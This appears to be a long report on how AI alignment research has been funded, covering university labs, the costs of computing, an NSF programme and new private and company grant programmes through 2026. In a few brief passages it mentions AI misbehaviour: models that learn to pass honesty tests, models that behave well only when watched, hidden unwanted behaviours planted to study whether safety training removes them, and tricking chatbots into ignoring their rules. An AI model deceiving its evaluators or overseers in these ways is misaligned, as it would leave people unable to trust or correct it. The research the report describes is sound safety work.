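Critics of theoretical work argue that experiments on real models now teach more than theory does. The forum post *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* criticises the Alignment Research Center's theory as "galaxy-brained math proofs". The post expresses respect for Christiano but argues that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, often from crude tricks, and predicts that researchers will align such systems in the same way. The 2023 edition of the survey makes a related point in passing, that theory "used to be all we could do". When MIRI began agent foundations in 2013, there were no general-purpose language models to experiment on. Defenders of mainstream work add that demonstrations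 of models misbehaving have probably influenced policy more than any theorem.

Honesty is harder to test than capability, which weakens the comparison with ordinary progress in AI. Engineers who try a trick to make a model more capable can quickly test whether it worked. A trick for making a model honest may seem to work because the model has learned to pass the test. Some theory is therefore needed, but that doesn't mean existing theories are close to adequate.

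Both sides can point to research on sparse autoencoders, a method of breaking a model's internal activity into parts. The reviewers estimate that the number of people working on it grew from 10–50 in 2024 to 50–100 in 2025, when they listed 44 outputs. Their entry also cites a paper which found that the method seems to "interpret" even networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported poor results on practical tasks and gave the method a lower priority. Wentworth could use this as an example of many researchers working where progress is easiest. His critics could answer that the experimenters found the weakness themselves within about two years, while MIRI's leaders took about ten to lose hope in agent foundations.

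### How well the staff numbers fit

Wentworth's account could mean that theorists leave for experiments or that newcomers never take up theory. The numbers fit the second reading better. None of the five programmes clearly shrank between 2023 and 2025, and most theory groups stayed very small while experimental areas such as sparse autoencoders grew by tens of people. Theory's share of the field therefore probably fell even though few theorists left.

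Theorists changed their methods in at least one clear case. Alex Turner and Quintin Pope proposed shard theory, which treats an agent as a collection of partial influences, each active in some situations, rather than as pursuing a single goal. The 2023 edition listed it under theory, with about four people working on it. By 2024 the reviewers described it as "more of an empirical ML agenda". Turner now works at Google DeepMind, and one of his listed papers is about steering the company's Gemini models by altering their internal activity.

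Publications show a similar imbalance. For 2025, Arb Research lists about 65 outputs across nine areas of theory and 57 for red-teaming alone, in which researchers attack models to find their weaknesses. The comparison favours experimenters, because theorists tend to publish less often and the reviewers admit that they mostly capture work that is already clear enough to turn into a paper. Wentworth would say that funders and students are also biased towards such work.

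Pessimism among theorists may also have kept people away. A commenter on Wentworth's post argued that when MIRI, the pioneer of agent foundations, in effect declared defeat, many people concluded that any similar approach was doomed. That conclusion may have been too broad, because singular learning theory came from statistics and computational mechanics from physics, and MIRI's leaders had not spent ten years working on either field.

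New groups continue to form. Dellago's LessWrong page includes announcements for AIXI Labs, which will study a mathematical model of an ideal agent, and Principia, a London programme on how modern networks learn and generalise. Principia advertised for two or three researchers on six-month contracts. Its leader, Andrew Saxe, already ran an academic group that used small models to study learning, funded by sources such as the Wellcome Trust that have little to do with AI safety. The organisation Iliad planned a five-day conference, Agent Foundations 2026, for about 35 people.

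## University alignment groups: grants and computing power

Andrew Saxe's academic group has science funders that have little to do with AI safety, but most university groups that set out to work on alignment have relied on the same few donors as MIRI and the independent researchers. In early 2021 Adam Gleave, then a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), thought that only one academic lab, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, had a "critical mass" of people in technical AI safety, as he wrote in the fund's grant report *May 2021* (2021).

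Three smaller groups also became well known. Jacob Steinhardt leads one at Berkeley, David Krueger started one at Cambridge, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell leads the Algorithmic Alignment Group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Universities usually pay professors a salary, but professors have to raise their own money for students, engineers and computers.

### Four groups and their donors

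The table lists the main grants with known dates.

| Group | Date | Donor | Amount | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI | August 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $5,555,550 | 5 years | Launch |
| CHAI | January 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $11,955,246 | 5 years | Research and student training |
| Steinhardt | December 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $1,111,000 | 3 years | Students |
| Steinhardt and CHAI | March 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $1,443,540 | 3 years | Shared computers |
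| Steinhardt | May 2025 | Open Philanthropy | $2,587,634 | 3 years | Computing power |
| Krueger | February 2021 | LTFF | $200,000 | – | Students and computers |
| Krueger | First half of 2021 | Jaan Tallinn | $1,000,000 | – | General support |
| MIT group | September 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $30,000 | 3 years | General support |

CHAI, led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, depended on one donor from the start. The launch grant, described in Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*, was about $1.1 million a year. The renewal raised this to $2.4 million a year. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* notes that the amount was revised in April 2024, which probably explains why older accounts put the grant at about $11 million.

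Open Philanthropy had given CHAI more than $17.1 million by June 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given about $780,000 and EA Funds about $120,000. On those figures, Open Philanthropy supplied 95% of the money. But the forum's total for the Survival and Flourishing Fund is too low to include the $898,000 that Tallinn gave in 2021 to support Andrew Critch, a researcher at CHAI. Including that grant lowers Open Philanthropy's share to about 90%.

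CHAI also received money through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that buys equipment and hires staff for university researchers. Open Philanthropy gave BERI $1,126,160 to help set up a computer cluster for CHAI and hire a part-time administrator to run it, according to Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy also reports giving BERI $500,000 over two years for CHAI interns' stipends, software and computing. CHAI's two large grants account for nearly all of the $17.1 million, so the forum's total probably leaves out the money for BERI.

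Steinhardt's group had the same main donor. The money for students, recorded in Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)*, paid for work on making models reliable and on teaching them what people value. With the two computing grants and $100,000 for the lab's operations from Open Philanthropy, the total was about $5.2 million, including the full cost of the cluster that the group shared with CHAI. More than three-quarters of that was for computing power. The group may have had other grants, but its needs were very different from those of a theorist whose whole budget is a salary.

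Krueger's first money was an LTFF grant, which the AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *David Krueger* dates to 15 February 2021. LTFF's managers expected the Survival and Flourishing Fund to support him too, and the two funds agreed that the first $120,000 of any such support would go back to LTFF. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists $1 million from Tallinn for the group, so if both funds kept to the agreement, LTFF's net contribution was $80,000. According to Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy added $250,000 over four years. Open Philanthropy reports that it also gave BERI $140,050 to work with Krueger.

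The small grant to the MIT group also went through BERI. According to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Algorithmic Alignment Group*, it follows earlier support in March 2024. At $10,000 a year, it would cover some travel and equipment but not a student. Hadfield-Menell's larger known grant came from a 2022 Open Philanthropy round.

### The 2022 round for professors

In April 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended grants, now recorded at $16.6 million in total, for alignment projects that used deep learning, the method behind modern AI. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists 24 recipients, nearly all at universities, with an average grant of about $690,000. Hadfield-Menell and Krueger were among them, but most of the others led ordinary machine learning or language groups. The round therefore spread alignment research to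 many more departments without creating another center like CHAI.

Ajeya Cotra put Open Philanthropy's technical grants for 2022 at about $25 million. If that total includes the whole round, about two-thirds of the year's technical money went to academics through this one decision. The decision came before Cotra took over, but the FTX grantees she helped in her first months were also mostly professors. University researchers were therefore closer to Open Philanthropy's technical programme than independent researchers, and its staff shortage probably hurt them less.

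Open Philanthropy invited applications for the 2022 round, but it didn't hold another broad open call for technical safety research until 2025. A call in November 2023 covered only benchmarks for agents built on language models. A professor who became interested in any other part of alignment in 2023 would have waited about two years for an open call.

### Why donors wanted academic labs

Gleave expected Krueger's group to let students who already cared about safety study it under a supervisor who shared that concern, instead of joining a lab that worked on something else. He estimated that this would save them six months to a year after graduating, because they would already know the literature and have clearer ideas. He also thought a professor could recruit students who had never met effective altruists, and perhaps influence senior colleagues.

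He wanted to be selective about funding academic labs. He thought most of the best academic AI research happened at around 20 universities, and he would have been more excited by a new lab at Stanford or MIT than by one at Cambridge. He also expected that more experienced safety researchers would soon become professors, which would make each new lab less important. He thought the grant only just met LTFF's bar on its short-term benefits.

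LTFF did not restrict how Krueger spent the grant, so he could have supported a student whom LTFF would have rejected. Gleave accepted this risk because Krueger had a strong incentive to choose good students and had to make them offers quickly. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund says that the grant supported several well-regarded papers, but its managers are the people who made the grant, and Tallinn's much larger gift funded the same group.

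### Fellowships

Some students bring their own funding, so they don't depend on their supervisor's grants. LTFF was wary of paying for whole doctorates. Gleave argued that governments, universities and professors already funded most strong candidates, so LTFF's applicants were disproportionately people other funders had turned down. He made an exception for Amon Elders, who received $250,000 for a doctorate in computer science with a focus on AI safety. Elders had five offers, including one from Oxford, but as a foreign student in Britain he was ineligible for most scholarships.

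Gleave was more willing to top up the income of students who already had a place. An anonymous Oxford student had a stipend of £15,000 a year, about $21,000 at the time. Gleave thought another $20,000 a year might let such a student work two to eight more productive hours a week, for instance by paying for a cleaner. Over 50 weeks, that is 100 to 400 extra hours, at $200 to $50 an hour. For a typical junior safety researcher, he would have been very happy to pay $50 an hour but would have leaned against paying $200.

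The Future of Life Institute's Vitalik Buterin fellowships support doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers who want to work on existential risks from AI. The institute also pays for some travel. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts a cryptocurrency donation that the institute received in 2021 at $665 million, more than 50 times CHAI's largest grant. Few donors could do more for academic alignment, but the institute mainly campaigns for limits on AI and decides how much of its money goes to researchers.

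Public fellowships are far larger but are not aimed at alignment. According to McAleese, one US government programme supports about 2,000 new graduate students a year across the sciences and accepts about 16% of applicants. In 2022 Britain announced £117 million for 10 to 15 doctoral centres in AI, each training at least 50 students. "Responsible and trustworthy" AI was one of their subjects, alongside health, defence and farming. A student of alignment could win one of these places, but would have to compete with students from the rest of computer science.

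How much academia contributes depends on what counts as alignment. McAleese's estimates range from $220,000 to $64 million a year. The low figure covers only academics connected with effective altruism. Another estimate he cites puts academia's contribution at roughly the same level as the movement's, because so many academics study related subjects such as transparency and robustness. His preferred figure is near the bottom of the range, so most people who call themselves alignment researchers would not have found much government money to apply for.

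### The National Science Foundation's programme

The US government came closest to funding alignment directly through the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, a partnership between the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of academic computer science, and Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. NSF's call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), offered $10 million in each of 2023 and 2024. Open Philanthropy gave $5 million of the $20 million, and the government provided the rest.

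Projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, or up to $1.5 million over four. NSF expected to fund up to five smaller projects and four larger ones at each deadline, which would cost $10 million if all nine got the maximum. Only US institutions could apply, so Krueger's group at Cambridge was ineligible.

The NSF call listed "competently achieving unintended objectives" among the failures it hoped to prevent. This is a central worry in alignment, because a capable system that pursues the wrong goal can do more damage than one that breaks. But NSF also required each proposal to define safety precisely, justify that definition for a particular system and provide rigorous evidence that the system met it. This is harder to do for a chatbot than for a self-driving car. An engineer can require the car to stay at least two metres from pedestrians in all but one in a million trips, then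 test or prove whether it does, but nobody has an equally precise rule for a chatbot's honesty.

The larger projects also had to run experiments on a real system. NSF excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, so a proposal about tricking a chatbot into ignoring its rules could have been out of scope. McAleese had guessed from a summary of the programme that resistance to such attacks would be one of its main subjects.

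NSF announced the first awards in autumn 2023. It spent $10.9 million on 11 projects at 15 institutions, according to NSF, or about $990,000 each. The projects divide roughly as follows:

| Subject | Projects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Robots, vehicles, power grids and other autonomous systems | 6 | A University of Virginia project to find rare situations in which self-driving software fails |
| General methods for learning safely | 3 | A University of Wisconsin–Madison project to detect inputs unlike anything a system has seen |
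| Generative AI, including language models | 2 | A Harvard project on mathematical assurances for systems like ChatGPT |

Mallon (2023), in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*, reported that members of the University of Pennsylvania's robotics laboratory had a part in two of the 11 grants. Berkeley shared two projects, one of them about power systems, with other universities.

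If the two projects on generative AI were of average size, they received about $2 million, while Open Philanthropy's quarter of the round came to about $2.7 million. For a donor who cared only about language models, the partnership may therefore have funded less relevant research than direct grants would have. In the partnership's favor, some of the methods may carry over. A technique that warns a robot when it is outside its training conditions could help with a language model too. The partnership also gave computer scientists who had never considered alignment a reason to work on safety.

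The second and last deadline was in January 2024. If NSF kept to its $20 million total, it had about $9 million left for that round. The call covered only two years, and NSF has since archived it. The Trump administration cancelled many NSF grants in 2025 and asked Congress to cut the agency's budget heavily, so a third round would have been hard to get. But those cuts came after the programme had ended, so they can't be why it lasted only two years.

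NSF planned to use standard grants, which commit a project's whole budget at the start, so researchers did not need a new budget from Congress each year. The agency could still cancel an award. The three-year projects from the first round reach their limit around the end of 2026, and their leaders will need another funder.

Private donors have partly replaced NSF. In March 2026 Ohio State University, which had shared one of the 2023 awards, held a seminar for its professors on private funding for AI research. TDAI's *Event Recap* (2026) describes presentations on Coefficient Giving and on Schmidt Sciences, a newer foundation with several open calls.

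### What happened when grants ended, and who left

Open Philanthropy renewed the largest grants that had come up for renewal by 2025. It replaced CHAI's five-year launch grant seven months before that grant was due to end. The money for the cluster that Steinhardt's lab shared with CHAI was due to last until about March 2025. In May, Open Philanthropy gave the lab 79% more for computing over the next three years, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research*.

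CHAI's position in 2026 was weaker. Its second five-year grant was due to run out around January, and it had received nothing in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main rounds of 2024 and 2025. CHAI may not have applied, but it relied mainly on one donor, so it most needed money from its second donor as that grant neared its end.

Few of the people who left these groups left because a grant ran out. Samuel Bowman, who received one of the 2022 grants at New York University, later moved to Anthropic, where researchers do not have to raise money for chips. Linch reports that Lawrence Chan left a doctorate at CHAI for Redwood Research and then ARC Evals. Both stayed in technical work, so the field kept them, though universities lost a mentor and a student. Companies can attract such people even when their grants are secure.

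David Krueger became a research director at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. He is now an assistant professor at the University of Montreal and a member of Mila, an AI institute there. In 2025 he received a research chair, which CIFAR's *David Krueger* lists under Canada's national AI strategy. The chair gives an alignment researcher public support from outside the usual donors.

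### Which experiments need computing power

Modern AI research runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Theorists who prove results about idealised agents need almost none, and researchers who send questions to a company's model pay the company a fee instead. Those who look inside a model or change it need many more GPUs.

A language model with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, is small by current standards. Loading it takes about 14 gigabytes of memory, because each parameter typically takes up two bytes. One good GPU can hold that, so a student can study the model's internal activity on a single machine. Retraining the model takes far more memory. For each parameter, the computer usually stores the number itself, the latest correction to it and two running averages of past corrections. At four bytes each, that is 16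 bytes per parameter and 112 gigabytes in all, more than most single chips can hold. Researchers can save memory by adjusting only a small part of the model, but this may not produce the behaviour they want to study.

Suppose a doctoral student wants to know whether safety training removes an unwanted behavior hidden in a model. She trains the behavior in, then applies four kinds of safety training, repeating each with five random starting points because results vary by chance. If each of the 20 runs takes eight GPUs for six hours, the runs use 960 GPU-hours in total. Early trials and mistakes might double this to 1,920. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, the study would cost $3,840.

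A professor with a grant can afford that study. A student with two GPUs would have to run them constantly for 40 days, and the model wouldn't fit on them without memory-saving methods. The same study on a model ten times larger would cost about $38,000, more than many students earn in a year.

Training a new model is even harder. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens therefore needs about 8.4 × 10²² calculations. A powerful GPU that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second would take about 58,000 hours, which would cost roughly $117,000 at the same rent. Eight such GPUs would take about ten months. Someone who wants to study how goals form during training may need several such models.

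### What the groups had

When Krueger set up his group, the Cambridge laboratory he was joining had about two GPUs per student, scattered across small servers and workstations. A student there told Gleave that the shortage limited the experiments people could run and wasted their time. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund put the figure at fewer than two per member and said none was state of the art. By the arithmetic above, a student could examine a small model's internal activity on such machines but would struggle to retrain it.

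Berkeley's groups fared better, partly because they shared a cluster. A student may need 50 GPUs for a week and none for the next month, and a shared cluster can keep its chips busy with other people's work in between. Shauna Kravec and Nova DasSarma started with $50,000 from LTFF's sister fund to provide computers and technical help to safety researchers. Their project grew into Hofvarpnir Studios, which ran a cluster for Steinhardt's lab and for CHAI. Open Philanthropy granted it $1.44 million over three years from March 2022 (Good Ventures, *Hofvarpnir Studios — Compute Cluster for AI Safety Research*).

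At $2 per GPU-hour, that grant would rent about 27 GPUs continuously for three years. This is only a rough estimate, because prices were different in 2022 and Hofvarpnir also had to pay for upkeep. Twenty-seven GPUs is far more than two per student, but the grant had to serve two groups.

The arrangement may not have lasted the full term. In August 2023, 17 months into the grant, Linch wrote that Hofvarpnir "used to provide" computing for the two groups. In 2025, when Open Philanthropy next paid for Steinhardt's computing, it sent the money to his lab through the university. At the same assumed rent, the new grant would keep 49 GPUs running for three years. It would pay for over 600 studies like the student's, but only about 22 new models of the size in the example.

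Groups also need staff to run their computers, because a group with free hardware but no engineer may spend much of its time repairing software. The grant for CHAI's own cluster included money for a part-time administrator, and LTFF gave CHAI another $48,000 in 2021 to hire research engineers.

Researchers without their own donor could apply to use shared machines elsewhere. The Center for AI Safety has run a cluster for outside safety researchers. In January 2024, the US government began piloting the National AI Research Resource, which gives American researchers in any field access to computing from federal agencies and companies. The Alignment Project, a British-led fund, offers computing credits with its grants. Shared machines suit studies of a few thousand GPU-hours better than long training runs, because their managers have to divide the time among many users.

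### Shortages that alignment shares with other subjects

The shortage of computing power at Cambridge existed before Krueger arrived and affected his new colleagues as much as him. Anyone in academic machine learning who wants to retrain a large model has the same problem, whether the aim is to make the model honest or better at chemistry. A donor who bought computers only for alignment groups would help those groups but leave other academic researchers short.

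Much of what worries alignment researchers, such as a model that behaves well only when it detects that someone is watching, may appear only in capable models, so a cheap small one can be a poor substitute. The companies that make many of the strongest models keep the parameters private, and a professor can't use a grant to buy access to a model's internals. Companies can run those experiments on their own models, which helps explain why they attract academics.

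Open Philanthropy has given Steinhardt's group $2.6 million for computing alone because it cares about alignment research. Few university groups of any kind receive that much for computing from one donor. Krueger's first grants also let him buy machines that the rest of his laboratory could not afford. Groups with such a donor are probably better equipped than the average machine learning lab, but students elsewhere who want to study alignment have no such advantage.

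### Whether governance took the money

Cambridge already had a serious shortage of computing power in early 2021, two years before the surge of interest in AI policy. The shortage came from the price of chips and the small budgets of university labs. Open Philanthropy later increased its computing grants to Steinhardt while its governance work was also growing. NSF's programme paid only for technical research and ended on the schedule its founders had set.

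CHAI's loss of support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund is the most plausible case of displacement. It came in 2024, when governance groups first received more than half of the money in the fund's main round. But the $631,000 that CHAI received from the fund in 2023 was much less than the $2.4 million a year it got from Open Philanthropy, and FAR AI and METR, which are not university groups, lost far more from the same fund.

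Governance had a clearer effect on how Krueger spent his time. He founded Evitable, a nonprofit that tries to raise public awareness of the risk of human extinction from AI. In *Evitable*, an appeal for donations on Manifund, he described the group as self-funded and said he expected money from the Future of Life Institute, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, LTFF or private donors. Two of those funds had paid to start his technical group in 2021. One donor said he gave because he thought raising public awareness in the United States was neglected and probably the best way to build support for an international halt to the most advanced AI development.

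If the two funds did support Evitable, the same donors paid Krueger first for technical research and then for advocacy. But he chose to take up advocacy himself, and he still runs a research programme in Montreal. Technical work has lost the part of his week that he now spends on the campaign, and a larger grant for his laboratory might not have changed his mind.

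## New private and company funds for technical alignment, 2023 to 2025

While LTFF was raising its funding bar, other donors were starting new programmes. At least seven programmes that paid for technical alignment research opened between June 2023 and early 2025, two of them with money from AI companies.

| Fund | Donors | Announced | Awarded | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightspeed Grants | Mainly Jaan Tallinn | $5 million | $9.6 million, 95 awards | No second round |
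| Manifund's regranting | An anonymous donor and others | $1.9 million for 2023 | $5.1 million, 331 grants by mid-2026 | Runs every year |
| Foresight Institute's AI safety grants | Not named | $1 million to $1.2 million a year | Unknown | Grew to about $5 million a year |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | A pool of donors | No target | Over 150 grants | Still running |
| Superalignment Fast Grants | OpenAI and Eric Schmidt | $10 million | Unknown | One call only |
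| AI Safety Fund | Four AI companies, three foundations and Tallinn | Over $10 million | Over $5 million in its second round | Spending what is left |
| Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10 million | About $10 million, 27 grants | New call in 2026 |

The seven overlap with each other and with the older funders. Tallinn gave to two of them, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, or his foundation gave to three. AISTOF pays some of its grants through Manifund. The totals therefore can't simply be added together. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* counts Lightspeed's money within the Survival and Flourishing Fund's.

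### Quick grants to individuals

Of the new funds, Lightspeed most resembled LTFF. In *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)*, Lightcone Infrastructure promised an application form that took one or two hours to fill in and, for urgent requests, an answer within 14 days. Individuals could apply for $5,000 to $5 million without a charity behind them.

Lightspeed received about 600 applications requesting roughly $150 million. Habryka thought that $15 million to $20 million of those requests met the standard he had used at LTFF and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which was three or four times Lightspeed's budget. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists the 95 final awards and the first payment for each. The first payment was zero for 27 of them, in some cases because Lightspeed had initially rejected the applicant and reversed its decision after receiving more money.

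Sixty-eight of the awards had no receiving charity listed. They totaled about $4.7 million, averaging $69,000, and most went to individuals and small projects. For comparison, LTFF was about $2.7 million short in September of what it wanted to spend over the next six months. Lightspeed probably did more than any other new fund to replace what independent researchers were losing. About a sixth of its money went to theory. The list included MATS but not AI Safety Camp.

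Lightspeed never ran again. In *I'm interested to know why we haven't seen Lightspeed Grants again?*, Habryka explained that the round had taken about eight months of Lightcone's staff time, plus $20,000 for each of five evaluators, and that he would need around $500,000 a year to repeat it. He also blamed the FTX lawsuit and Open Philanthropy's refusal to fund anything but LessWrong. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) describes slightly broader support, with $2.59 million over two years for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and a $370,000 "exit grant" for everything else. The $500,000 Habryka said he needed would have been about 5% of what Lightspeed gave away. Lightcone Commons, which he opened in 2026, covers such costs by charging its donors 5% on top of each grant.

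Manifund started regranting the same summer, after an anonymous donor who admired the FTX Future Fund's regrantors offered $1.5 million. Five well-known people could each give away up to about $400,000. Manifund used its own grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund to give eleven other regrantors budgets of about $50,000 each. According to Manifund's review of 2023, technical AI safety projects received $1.57 million that year and AI governance projects $112,000.

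Evan Hubinger of Anthropic made nine grants, but most of Manifund's other well-known regrantors were too busy to make many until the last weeks of the year. They then offered more money than the budget allowed, and Manifund had to turn down two projects it would normally have approved. Open Philanthropy had similar trouble that year.

Some of the early grants went very well. After Joseph Bloom had worked independently for six months, a regrantor gave him $25,000 to continue for another six. He now leads work on model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute. Timaeus started with $143,000 from four regrantors. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) reports that Timaeus later merged with Resolution, and that this led to a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, the funder's largest for AI safety. That is more than all seven new funds combined had announced. Manifund chose these examples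 while asking for donations, and a later grant shows that another funder was convinced, not that the research was good. Still, small grants kept Timaeus, a theory-based group, going until a large funder could judge it.

### A change in what regrantors supported

Technical work received a smaller share of the money in Manifund's next large programme, which ran from April 2025 to June 2026. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 146 grants totalling $2.0 million. The 20 best-funded projects received about $1.5 million. By a rough sorting of their descriptions, about a third of that paid for technical research or training, and over 40% for strategy research or for explaining AI to the public. The largest sum, $365,000, went to Forethought, which studies how the world should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI. A feature film about people gradually losing control to AI received $100,000.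 Even if every smaller project had been technical, technical work would have received only a little over half of the programme's money, down from about three-quarters in 2023.

Technical researchers themselves made much of the choice to fund strategy work. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, gave Forethought $200,000. Ethan Perez, a safety researcher at Anthropic, gave it $100,000 because its ideas had influenced his research. Manifund had not told them to favour strategy. The change seems to reflect a shift in what some technical researchers thought was missing, and it may also reflect that technical projects could get much more money elsewhere by then.

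Theory received at most about $175,000, or 9%. Nearly half of that went to one project on "acausal" interactions, in which agents that cannot communicate still take account of each other's reasoning. Regrantors also gave $135,000 to Lightcone.

### Funds with their own subjects

The Foresight Institute, a Californian nonprofit that promotes new technologies, chose areas it thought other funders had overlooked. It began with neurotechnology, computer security for AI systems, and situations in which many AI systems interact, and later added the automation of research and forecasting. Its budget rose to between $1.5 million and $2 million a year, according to *New funding category open in Foresight's AI safety grants*, and to around $5 million in 2025, when *Request for Proposals, AI Safety Grant* offered grants from $10,000 to over $300,000.

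Few agent foundations researchers could have used this money. The Foresight Institute would not consider anything outside its areas, and its *Guidelines and Policies* (2025) favoured projects with concrete results within one to three years. Its neurotechnology area did include simulating human brains on computers, which MIRI's leaders had come to prefer to alignment theory. By 2026 the programme had changed again, and fundsforNGOs, a grant directory, lists it as offering about $3 million a year in grants of up to $100,000, for subjects that also include AI for science and longevity.

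JueYan Zhang, a former investment manager, started the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) in September 2023 to fill urgent gaps quickly. Schmidt Sciences' undated profile *JueYan Zhang* says the fund had raised over $10 million and paid out over $7 million. Manifund's later *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund* says it had raised more than $30 million. AISTOF pays for governance work and audits of AI systems as well as alignment, so only part of the $30 million counts as technical funding. The 46 projects it has supported through Manifund received about $100,000 each, several times the typical grant from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF).

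### OpenAI, the AI companies and Eric Schmidt

In December 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million in grants, funded jointly with Eric Schmidt and named after Superalignment, OpenAI's project on controlling AI systems far more capable than people. The *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered $100,000 to $2 million to university groups, nonprofits and individuals. They also offered graduate students one-year fellowships of $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research. Applicants needed no experience in alignment.

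OpenAI named three main subjects: interpretability, using AI to help people judge the work of other AI systems, and whether a strong model can learn the right lessons from a weaker supervisor, as it would have to if people trained something smarter than themselves. It also invited other ideas, but its examples, such as resistance to attack and new tests for models, were mostly experimental too.

OpenAI's Superalignment team closed in May 2024, when its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, but the grants were not cancelled. Six months later, the University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024) announced an award and put the acceptance rate below 2%. If the average award was $250,000, the programme made about 40 awards and had more than 2,000 applicants. Neuronpedia, a set of open interpretability tools that had begun with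 $2,500 from a Manifund regrantor, also received a grant. OpenAI held no second call, so grantees who wanted to continue had to find another funder. Its next large gift to outside researchers was $7.5 million for the British-led Alignment Project.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, set up the AI Safety Fund. The fund limited its first round of grants, in 2024, to research on deployed versions of the most advanced general-purpose models, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. This excluded proofs about idealised agents and experiments on small networks that researchers had trained themselves.

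The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the 11 proposals chosen from over 100 in the fund's second round. Seven measure what models can do or how they fail, mostly in biology and cyberattacks. The other four cover monitoring AI agents, detecting biological threats, and how groups of models enforce rules on one another. None is clearly about theory or interpretability.

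Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, mainly funds academic research. Its 27 grants averaged about $370,000, enough to pay a small university team for a year or two.

### Who the new money reached

Not every fund publishes enough to sort its awards. This table covers four for which there is some evidence.

| Fund | Individuals | Universities | Theory | Interpretability | Evaluations |
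|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightspeed | About half the money, with small projects | Few | About $1.6 million | At least $0.4 million | At least $0.3 million |
| Manifund, 2025–26 | Many small grants | Few | Up to $175,000 | About $40,000 | Over $100,000 |
| Superalignment Fast Grants | Eligible, from $100,000 | Eligible | Not a named subject | Named subject | Named subject |
| AI Safety Fund, second round | None | 4 of 11 | None | None | 7 of 11 |

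Independent researchers gained most from the new funds in 2023, when they most needed help, but Lightspeed ran only one round and Manifund was small. The larger programmes that followed made grants too big for someone who wanted $40,000 to live on for six months. University groups did better from 2024 because the Fast Grants and Schmidt Sciences suited professors who had students and computing to pay for.

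Theorists did well in only one funding round. By the time MIRI closed its agent foundations team in June 2024, Lightspeed had already stopped making grants, and neither company programme had listed a topic that fitted the team's work. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals also left out agent foundations.

### The OpenAI Foundation and gifts from employees

Much larger sums from people and institutions close to the AI companies began to arrive in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, made no AI safety grants in 2025. By mid-2026 it had announced about $130 million of grants and planned to give away $1 billion across all its causes that year. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the foundation's work on "AI resilience", which covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. Alignment could fall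 under the safety of AI models, but how much money it will get is unclear.

One rough estimate puts the foundation's AI safety giving for 2026 at $250 million. It has about two people working on AI safety, so each would have to direct $125 million, about five times what Ajeya Cotra recommended almost alone in the first ten months of 2023. A funder in that position is likely to make a few very large grants or pay others to choose grantees. Either way, small applicants would depend on whoever the funder trusts.

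AI company employees are the other new source of funding. Manifund wrote in 2026 that "everyone expects" a lot of money from Anthropic and OpenAI to reach AI safety soon, and that there are too few good projects to spend it on. Many of its best regrantors have worked at such companies, and until recently they had good judgement but little money. Manifund now wants them to fund part of their own regranting budgets, and first tried this with a programme of very small grants run by Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher. It argues that a person's first $100,000 of grants will often be better than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because people notice opportunities among those they know. Grants made this way would also favour applicants who already know someone at an AI company.

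### Depending on company money

The main worry about company funding is that it will shape the research. The AI Safety Fund's first round could pay only for work on models like its donors' products. Researchers who hope for another grant may also hesitate to publish criticism of the company that funded them. A company can also lose interest, as OpenAI did when it disbanded the team whose work the Fast Grants were meant to extend.

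Companies can fund alignment research without choosing the grantees, but this protects researchers only while an outside manager remains in charge. Particle's *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project* reports that OpenAI said its money would not influence the project's selection of grantees, which the UK AI Security Institute oversees. The AI Safety Fund also began with an outside manager, the Meridian Institute. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own body, took over the fund.

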